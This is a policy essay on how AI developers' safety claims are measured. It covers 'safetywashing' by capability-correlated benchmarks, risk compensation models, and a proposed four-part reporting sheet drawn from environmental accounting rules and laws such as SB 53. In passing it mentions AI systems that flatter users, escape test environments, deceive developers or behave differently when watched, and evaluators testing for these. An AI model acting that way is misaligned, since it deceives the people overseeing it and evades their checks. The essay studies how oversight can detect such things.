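A developer can sometimes improve its safety scores without doing any safety work, because some safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren and colleagues gave the name "safetywashing" to presenting capability improvements as safety progress. Their study no longer describes current models, but it still shows clearly how to check for the problem.

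They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Using principal component analysis, a statistical technique, they found the weighted combination of these results on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71 per cent of the variation between models, so they used it as a measure of general ability. They then checked how closely the ranking of models by ability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of −1 would mean that one ranking is the reverse of the other.

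| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike when making decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get around its safeguards | −0.31 |
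| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |

Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked general ability at least as closely as a typical capability benchmark did. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study had this problem. It was hard to predict which ones would, although knowing what is ethical seemed to depend on ability much more than behaving ethically did.

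The choice of formula can determine how closely a calibration score tracks accuracy. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of it, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another measure, based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 0.20. Suppose one model is 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time, and another is 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score adds a second term, which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the more accurate model gets a better score despite being no better calibrated.

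An improvement on a safety measure can be real even when the measure correlates highly with capability. A more capable model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more truthful. But its developer has not shown that safety work caused the improvement, and the same increase in ability probably came with more knowledge of weapons.

The correlations may have changed since 2024. Ren and colleagues noted that some older tests may once have measured something separate from ability but stopped doing so as models improved. More recent experiments try to separate safety from ability by comparing versions of the same model. Chen and colleagues reduced bad behaviour while largely preserving general ability, and OpenAI checked that its three versions scored about the same on science questions and programming problems before comparing their behaviour. A safety improvement in such an experiment is unlikely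 to be just an increase in ability.

A scorecard that compares different companies' models has no such control. One of the four sets of benchmarks in the Future of Life Institute's Index comes from the Center for AI Safety, where many of Ren's co-authors worked. It covers resistance to misuse, calibration and honesty under pressure. Most of these are kinds of test that were separate from ability in 2024, provided the calibration test uses the right formula. On the other three sets, a developer might still gain points just by releasing a more capable model.

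### When safer models lead to more use

Safety work could also increase total harm if it makes a larger release acceptable. Suppose one in 10 million uses of a model causes serious harm, and people use it a billion times a year, which makes 100 cases of harm a year. A new safeguard halves the rate to one in 20 million, so the developer opens the model to many more customers. Use triples, and the total rises to 150 cases a year.

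| | Uses per year | Harm per use | Expected cases of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| After | 3 billion | 1 in 20 million | 150 |

If safety work halves a model's expected harm per use but use triples, total expected harm rises by half, from 100 to 150. It would have stayed at 100 if use had only doubled.

Whether the safeguard is to blame depends on what would have happened without it. If use would have tripled anyway, there would have been 300 cases, and the safeguard prevented half of them. If use would have grown only to 1.4 billion, there would have been 140 cases, and the safeguard led to 10 more. AI use was growing fast in 2026 for many reasons, so a rise in use after a new safeguard is weak evidence that the safeguard caused the rise.

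The release of Fable 5 is better evidence, because Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public and released this successor only with more safeguards. So the safeguards seem to have made the wider release possible. That release may have raised or lowered total risk, depending on how well the safeguards worked, and it also gave the public a useful model.

Economists call this kind of response risk compensation. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled it for AI in a 2022 working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*. An interactive version from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, begins with a hypothetical in which researchers discover how to align many AI systems, though not all, with little loss of performance, and tell every company and government.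 The model explores whether this would make the world safer.

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a related model that its author developed with Trager and Emery-Xu. In the model, competing developers divide their spending between safety, which determines the probability of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. Each dollar spent on safety is a dollar less for performance, which is the "safety tax" of the title. Better safety knowledge lowers the tax, and a developer can use the saving to be safer or to compete harder.

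A small race with invented numbers, simpler than either model, shows how these choices can affect total risk. Two identical developers compete for a prize worth *V*. Each chooses a level of performance, *p*, and its chance of winning equals its share of their combined performance. Every unit of performance adds *k* to the probability of a disaster, which would cost each developer *L*. The first developer's expected payoff is:

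V × p₁/(p₁ + p₂) − L × k × (p₁ + p₂)

Each developer raises its performance until the expected loss from one more unit equals the gain from a better chance of winning. For identical developers, this happens at p = V/(4kL). The total probability of disaster is then 2kp = V/(2L).

The probability of disaster does not depend on *k*, the danger per unit of performance. If the prize is worth $8 billion and a disaster would cost each developer $100 billion, the probability is 4 per cent however good the safety methods are. When better methods halve *k* from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, each developer doubles its performance from 2 units to 4, which cancels the whole benefit.

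That result holds only if fear of disaster is all that restrains the developers. If each unit of performance also costs $1 billion in chips and staff, p becomes V/(4(kL + 1)), with the money in billions. Halving *k* then reduces the probability of disaster from 2 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, so the better methods cut the risk by a third instead of a half.

Total risk rises when performance or use grows by a larger factor than the danger per unit shrinks. The clearest case is a model that would not have been released without the safety work. Suppose a release would earn a developer $2 billion but carries a 3 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost it $100 billion. The expected loss is $3 billion, so the developer keeps the model back and it adds no risk. If better safety methods halve the chance to 1.5 per cent, the expected loss falls to $1.5 billion and the developer releases the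 model. A real improvement in safety has then raised the risk of disaster from zero to 1.5 per cent.

So compensation should be strongest among developers that had been holding back because of the danger. A reckless developer would have released the model at a 3 per cent risk anyway, so the same improvement would halve its risk. Shortages of chips and money probably limit training at most developers more than fear does, which suggests that better safety methods usually lower the risk from training by more than compensation adds. Compensation is a more serious worry for release, where Anthropic's handling of Mythos shows that danger can be the main limit.

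A higher risk can be worth taking if the benefits are large enough, but the developer counts only its own losses. If the disaster in the example would also cost other people $900 billion, the expected loss to everyone is $15 billion, and the release does more harm than good unless the public gains more than $13 billion from it. If the developer were liable for more of that damage, it would wait for better safeguards. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* similarly concludes from the 2022 model that technical safety research is probably very important but may not be enough without attention to how people deploy and govern it.

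Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that capability research can increase a reasonable developer's safety budget. If each further gain in usefulness matters less than the one before, a developer with a very useful model can more easily give up some usefulness for safety. This may not happen in a close race, because a competitor with an equally useful model could win customers by giving up less usefulness.

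## Changing the measurements so that the two cannot be confused

To see whether a developer has reduced its risk, a reader needs separate figures for how much capability work it does, how well its safeguards perform and what else it funds. Regulators and accountants have long dealt with a similar problem in environmental reporting, and several of their rules limit netting, which means subtracting good works from harm and reporting only the result. AI reporting should copy some of these rules and avoid the gaps in others.

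### Rules that already limit netting

The European Union requires ESG raters to give separate environmental, social and governance ratings by default, but they may still publish a blended rating if they disclose the weights. Separate ratings would stop a power company from using a good board to make up for a dirty coal plant. They would not stop it from using a wind research centre to do so, because the plant and the centre both count towards the environmental rating. The power company in the earlier example scored 20 for core conduct, which had a weight of 0.4, and 40 for side activities, which had a weight of 0.3. Without governance, its weighted average is 28.6. Raising the side activities score to 90 would lift that average to 50, as would raising the core conduct score to 57.5.

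The regulation has applied for only five months, so there are no results to judge yet. The EU published the detailed disclosure rules on 28 July, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), and ESMA gave existing raters until 2 November to apply for authorisation. The European Commission must evaluate the regulation by 2 January 2029. The regulation's most useful provision may be the requirement that raters tell their clients, and many of the companies they rate, which indicators they use in each category and how they weight them. Clients could then work out how much a research centre adds to a score. But raters don't have to reveal trade secrets, and the regulation exempts nonprofits that publish free ratings for non-commercial purposes.

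The EU taxonomy, a classification of environmentally sustainable business activities, has a stricter rule. An activity qualifies only if it contributes substantially to one of six environmental goals and does no significant harm to the other five. A wind farm that destroys a protected wetland does not qualify, however much it reduces carbon dioxide emissions.

However, the test applies to activities rather than whole companies, so it prevents netting within an activity but not across a company. Suppose the power company earns $800 million from coal and $200 million from wind farms that pass the test. It can report that 20 per cent of its revenue qualifies. If it doubles its wind revenue and burns as much coal as before, the figure rises to 33 per cent.

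Companies also find the test hard to apply. In *The “Do No Significant Harm (DNSH)” Criteria*, Schneider, Bartels and colleagues (2026) interviewed eleven companies in Austria, which complained of unclear wording and missing data from suppliers. Companies interpreted some criteria differently, which makes their reports harder to compare. They had less trouble where a criterion matched a permit or management system they already had. The sample is small, and the interviews took place before the EU simplified the criteria on pollution.

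That simplification took effect in January 2026. It also cut the number of data points by about 64 per cent for companies outside finance, according to HSF Kramer's *Omnibus update EU Taxonomy Delegated Act enters into force*. The Commission has since published drafts of a wider revision in response to complaints that the criteria are too complex and duplicative (Mondaq's *EU Taxonomy Overhaul*).

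The GHG Protocol, a partnership that writes the most widely used standards for counting corporate emissions, has the clearest rule on carbon credits. Its *Actions and Market Instruments Phase 1 Progress Update White Paper* (2026) explains that companies must report credits and other project-based reductions separately from their inventory, the physical count of what they emit. A company that emits 100 tonnes and buys credits for 30 must report an inventory of 100 tonnes, not 70, and can list the credits elsewhere.

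The standard also covers relocation. If the power company sells its coal plant, it must recalculate its emissions for the base year (the past year it measures progress against) as if it had never owned the plant. In the earlier example, its base-year soot would fall from 100 units to 20, the same as its current figure, so the sale would not look like a reduction.

Purchased electricity is a partial exception. Many companies have to report two emissions figures for it, one based on the local grid and one that accounts for certificates they have bought for clean power. A company that uses 100 gigawatt-hours from a grid emitting 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour reports 40,000 tonnes of emissions by the grid method. If it buys wind farm certificates for all of that power, the other figure can be zero. Reporting both figures is informative, but a company can choose to advertise only the zero.

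Separate reporting has also been less common than GHG Protocol wanted. Its *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) attributes the "limited uptake" to the lack of a structure for such reporting. The organisation now proposes up to four statements: the physical inventory, an inventory that reflects purchasing contracts, an estimate of the effects of the company's actions compared with what would have happened otherwise, and indicators in units other than tonnes. It has not decided which of the new statements to make compulsory. It expects to publish a draft for comment in the second quarter of 2027 and the final standard in late 2028.

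The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a charity that checks companies' climate targets, does not let companies meet those targets by offsetting. The new version of its standard, *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026), was published on 11 June and takes effect on 1 February 2027. Companies that support climate projects elsewhere can earn separate recognition at one of three levels, but they may not subtract the results from their emissions inventory or count them towards their targets. They also may not count cuts in their own emissions towards the recognition.

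The highest level requires most large companies to spend at least $80 for every tonne they still emit, including emissions from their suppliers and customers. Most of the credits in the study by Kim and colleagues cost less than $4. To earn recognition again after its first round of targets under the new version, a company must also show substantial progress on its own emissions.

The SBTi's approval is still a single label, which can hide large differences between companies. Hans and Mooldijk (2026), in *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, note that the fast-fashion company Shein and H&M both won approval under the previous version, although their climate strategies differed substantially in integrity. They expect similar results from the new version because it gives companies so many ways to set and meet targets. For example, a company that has run out of direct options may use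 some certificates to meet a target even though its emissions inventory doesn't change.

### A sheet with four parts

AI developers could adopt the best of these rules: a physical count, separate statements, no item counted twice, and restated figures after a relocation. Their reports would then have four parts, and nobody would add them together.

| Part | Main measures | Source | Who could check | How a developer could game it |
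|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale and pace of capability work | Chip-hours for research and training, capability staff, large training runs, improvement on a fixed set of tasks | Chip logs, cloud bills, payroll, outside tests | A financial auditor and a technical evaluator | Label research as customer service, or move it to a partner |
| Safeguards on the core and their tested effect | Share of outside attacks that succeed, serious incidents in total and per task | Outside tests, monitoring records | Evaluators with access to models and logs | Train on the tests, or look less hard for incidents |
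| Decisions changed by safety findings | Runs and releases delayed, shrunk, restricted or cancelled | Plans recorded in advance, minutes, chip logs | Evaluators working inside the company | Plan runs it never meant to start, or call a commercial delay a safety delay |
| Side activities | Grants paid, research published, methods that other developers adopted | Bank records, publications | An auditor, recipients and other developers | Announce pledges, or value free computing at list price |

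Each piece of work would appear once. A published training method belongs under side activities until the developer builds it into a model, and any effect it then has belongs under safeguards. A grant of computing worth $10 million that costs the developer $3 million to provide would count as $3 million.

The sheet would have no total and no ratio of safety work to capability work. A ratio would be as ambiguous as safety's share of spending, which can rise either because safety work grows or because capability work shrinks.

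### Counting computing and staff

A developer can't hide research computing as easily if it must account for all of its chips. Suppose it runs 500,000 chips of one type, which provide 4.38 billion chip-hours a year (500,000 × 8,760). The developer divides these hours among research and training, safety work, mixed work, serving customers, and idle time. If the categories add up to only 4 billion, it has to explain the missing 380 million chip-hours, enough to keep about 43,000 chips busy all year.

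Real developers use several types of chip, so they would have to convert hours on each into hours on a reference chip. They would also have to include rented chips and chips that partners use to train models for them.

This method wouldn't catch every mislabelled hour. A model that generates practice problems for its successor is doing research, but in the logs it may look like a model answering customers. An evaluator could draw a random sample of jobs and check what each one was for.

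Mixed work needs its own category because people can reasonably disagree about how to split it. Suppose 100 of a developer's 1,000 technical staff work only on safety, 600 only on capability, and 300 on work that serves both, such as training models to follow instructions. The sheet would show all three numbers. Readers could then count anywhere from 100 to 400 people as safety staff, without relying on the developer's own split.

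The definitions also have to stay fixed. A developer that moved 50 people from "mixed" to "safety" by redefining the word would have to restate earlier years under the new definition. It would also have to restate earlier years if it moved a research group to a subsidiary or a partner.

Chip-hours don't fully capture pace, because better methods can get more out of the same chips. An outside group could track pace by testing each new model on the same kinds of task. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is this type of measure. Developers would eventually train for any fixed set of tasks, so the testers would have to keep some secret and replace them regularly.

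### Counting incidents

A developer should report serious incidents both as a total and as a rate, because growing use can raise the total while the rate falls.

The unit of use matters because an agent that works alone for eight hours has more chances to do damage than a chatbot that answers one question. If a developer counted each as one task, a rise in simple questions would lower its incident rate without making its agents any safer. The developer should therefore report agents separately and count their hours of unsupervised work.

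A developer may report few incidents only because it did not look for them. An evaluator can correct for this by planting test cases. Suppose the evaluator secretly inserts 100 staged incidents into a developer's records and the monitoring system catches 80. If the system also found 40 real incidents, the true number is probably about 50. A second developer that found 20 real incidents but caught only 20 of the 100 staged ones probably had about 100. A simple count of reported incidents would wrongly rank the second developer ahead of the first. The correction works only if the staged incidents are about as hard to spot as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.

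Random checks also help, but they can't rule out rare misbehaviour. If an evaluator reads 30,000 randomly chosen tasks and finds no serious misbehaviour, the true rate is very probably below about 1 in 10,000 (the usual estimate of the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of checks). A model that does a billion tasks a year could still misbehave seriously almost 100,000 times without contradicting that result.

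### Logging plans before they change

A log of delayed or cancelled runs and releases is useful only if it contains the original plans. Before each large training run, the developer would record the start date, the number of chip-hours, the intended use of the model and the earliest release date, and give a sealed copy to an outside evaluator. If the plan changed, the developer would add the date of the change, the reason, the work it gave up and what it used the chips for instead.

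For Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, for instance, a September entry that already gave a January start date would show that there was no delay.

Developers could pad their plans, for instance by setting every planned release date two months before they expect to release and then announcing a delay. An evaluator could detect this by comparing planned and actual dates for all projects. If projects with no safety problem also come out two months late, the developer's two-month "safety delays" are probably weak evidence that safety findings changed its schedule.

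The log should also include serious safety findings that changed nothing. A developer that had one serious finding and delayed one release behaved differently from one that had 30 and delayed one release. But acting on a high share of serious findings is not always a good sign, because staff might learn to call only easily fixed problems serious. To check for this, the evaluator would need a written definition of "serious" and access to the findings that fell just short of it.

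### Two developers with the same score

A scorecard grades two invented developers, Aster and Birch, by averaging three marks out of 100. Aster gets 40 for safeguards, 70 for policies and disclosure, and 85 for research and grants. Birch gets 80, 65 and 50, so both average 65.

Their sheets look very different. Where a cell has two figures, they are for last year and this year.

| | Aster | Birch |
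|---|---|---|
| **Capability work** | | |
| Research and training, in chip-hours | 300 million → 900 million | 400 million → 450 million |
| Capability staff | 900 → 1,500 | 780 → 800 |
| **Safeguards** | | |
| Successful outside attacks per 1,000 | 130 → 120 | 90 → 30 |
| Tasks | 1 billion → 3 billion | 1 billion → 1.5 billion |
| Serious incidents per 10 million tasks | 5 → 4 | 4 → 2 |
| Serious incidents | 500 → 1,200 | 400 → 300 |
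| **Changed decisions, this year** | | |
| Serious safety findings | 9 | 7 |
| Findings that changed a run or release | 1 | 4 |
| Largest change | A release delayed by one week | A run of 60 million chip-hours cancelled |
| **Side activities, this year** | | |
| Grants paid | $120 million | $15 million |

Aster can truthfully advertise a 20 per cent fall in its incident rate and eight times as much in grants as Birch. But its incidents more than doubled because people used its models three times as much, and its safeguards barely improved while its research computing tripled. In the average, its high mark for research and grants made up for its weak safeguards. If it doubled its grants next year, its score might rise again, but the sheet would show a change only in side activities.

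Birch's safeguards improved enough to reduce its incidents even though people used its models more. It is less clear whether Birch also practised substitution, because it cancelled a run of 60 million chip-hours but its research computing still grew by 50 million. If its recorded plans for the year came to 510 million, the cancellation reduced capability work, but if they came to 450 million, Birch used the freed chips for something else.

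The sheet also does not prove that Birch is less dangerous than Aster. A single theft of a very capable model could do more harm than all 1,500 of the two companies' incidents this year, and Aster's grants might pay for a discovery that makes every developer's models safer. Readers can see from the sheet what each developer did, but they still have to judge how much each part matters.

### What developers already have to disclose

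California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally.

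New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give regulators more detail about each of their most capable models than either state law requires.

| Part of the sheet | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
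|---|---|---|---|
| Capability work | No figures | No figures | Computing used to train each model, for regulators |
| Safeguards | Published summary of risk assessments, and incident reports within 15 days | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Detailed report on each model, and incident reports within 2 to 15 days |
| Changed decisions | No log | No log | A decision on whether the risk is acceptable, but no public log |
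| Side activities | No figures | No figures | No figures |

The EU's figure for computing covers one model at a time, so it leaves out most experiments, which can take far more computing than the final training runs.

All three sets of rules focus on models that a developer releases or uses. A developer that cancels a training run because of a safety finding may never have to report on that model. Reports under these rules are therefore least likely to include such cancellations, which are the clearest evidence of substitution.

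The incident reports fill part of the sheet but give no rate. California's definition of an incident mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, so an agent that escaped its test environment without hurting anyone might not qualify, unless it had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state will publish only anonymised summaries, so readers won't be able to match incidents to companies.

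SB 53 gives pledges some legal force, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. The fine is probably less of a deterrent than the bad publicity.

### What evaluators inside the companies could check

Outsiders can't confirm chip logs or cancelled plans from published documents, but people working inside a company might be able to. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

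METR's staff are well placed to check whether a safety finding changed a decision, since they could compare what researchers knew with what managers did. They could also plant staged incidents and read a random sample of agents' work. They could verify the chip-hours only if their access includes the systems that schedule jobs and the bills for rented computing. They would have to choose what to look at, since there would be six of them for more than 5,000 employees. A financial auditor could probably count staff and chips more cheaply.

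The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's authority. A bank examiner works for a government agency that can demand records and order changes, while METR is a nonprofit that works at Anthropic by agreement and can't do either.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), Transluce (which builds tools for studying how models behave), and Goodfire (which studies what happens inside models). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) explains that each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

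These groups are well suited to checking the part of the sheet on safeguards. Apollo could test whether a model behaves differently when it knows someone is watching, and Goodfire could look for signs of this inside the model. But nobody in the arrangement has the job of checking training plans or chip use unless an agreement covers them. The limits on scope may therefore matter more than the redactions, because readers can see where a report was redacted but not which topics were never examined.

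Delays matter too, because developers replace their models every few months. A report that an assessor held back for three months might describe a model that few customers still used.

Two rules would make these limits less harmful. Evaluators would mark every figure on the sheet as confirmed, contradicted, unchecked or withheld at the developer's request, and developers could not redact the mark. Before the work began, developers and evaluators would agree on a maximum delay. METR works at both companies, so it could make their sheets easier to compare by applying the same definitions at each.

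### Trade secrets and security

Rivals could learn a lot from a developer's sheet. They might infer from a sudden rise in training compute that a large model was on its way, and they would know from a planned start date how long they had to respond.

Developers could protect most of this by publishing changes instead of amounts. Aster, for example, would set its research computing in the base year at 100 and report a rise to 300, without revealing how many chips it has. Evaluators would see the real numbers. Wide bands, such as "100 million to 1 billion chip-hours", would work less well because Aster's threefold increase would stay inside one band. Plans for training runs could remain sealed until the model's release, or for a year if the developer cancels it.

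Some of these figures are less secret than companies might suggest. Anthropic, for example, has told investors its total spending on computing.

A general exemption for trade secrets could let a developer leave the sheet nearly blank by claiming that almost everything on it was confidential. California's law has a better rule, which lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security but requires it to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the full version for five years.

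Security is a stronger reason to withhold details of how an attack worked, because criminals could copy it. The sheet needs only the success rate, which helps an attacker much less. The rate could still show which developer is the easiest target, so an evaluator might withhold it for a fixed period, say 60 days, to give the developer time to repair the weakness. If late repairs extended the deadline, the developers with the worst safeguards could stay silent the longest.

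### The burden on small developers

Large companies find detailed reporting easier. ISS-Corporate's *What the EU Taxonomy Is Revealing About Corporate Transition Readiness* found that, among companies with revenue that could qualify under the taxonomy, well over 60 per cent of large and medium-sized ones reported some that did, compared with 40 per cent of small ones. The gap comes partly from differences in their businesses and partly from their capacity to gather evidence. A similar sheet for AI could make a careful start-up look worse than a careless large developer that has a compliance department.

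Most developers that train frontier models are not small, because the chips alone cost a great deal. The sheet could apply only to developers that use more than a set amount of computing power, with a shorter version for those just over the threshold. Revenue alone would be a poor threshold, since a company could raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it sold anything.

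Developers could also reuse records they already have, such as payroll, cloud bills, chip logs and the incident reports that the law requires. The Austrian companies' experience with permits suggests that these would be much cheaper than new surveys. Outside attacks and planted incidents would cost more. A government or an industry fund could pay for those at small developers, which would also keep the developers from choosing the cheapest and friendliest tester.

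### Growth as a black mark

A developer whose models become popular will have more customers, more chips and probably more incidents. Readers may treat every increase as a fault, even if people are using the models to cure diseases or write better software. A company might then look better on the sheet because its models sold poorly.

Reporting service to customers separately from research and training removes part of this problem. A developer that serves three times as many people with the same model would report no growth in capability work, and readers could tell from its incident rate whether each use had become safer. The log also distinguishes failure from caution, because a company that cancels a run for lack of money has no safety finding to record.

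Some of the objection remains, because research computing often does grow at successful companies and people disagree about whether that growth is harmful. The sheet doesn't have to settle this. It reports that Aster's computing tripled, which readers couldn't have learned from the composite score of 65. An investor who thinks faster progress is good can count the increase as a strength, while a regulator who thinks it is dangerous can treat it as a warning.

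Publishing the figures could still change how companies behave. If customers or governments punished growth at the few developers that reported it, capability work might relocate within the industry to developers that reported nothing, possibly with weaker safeguards. A law requiring every developer above the threshold to report would reduce this risk within one country, but not the risk that the work moves abroad.
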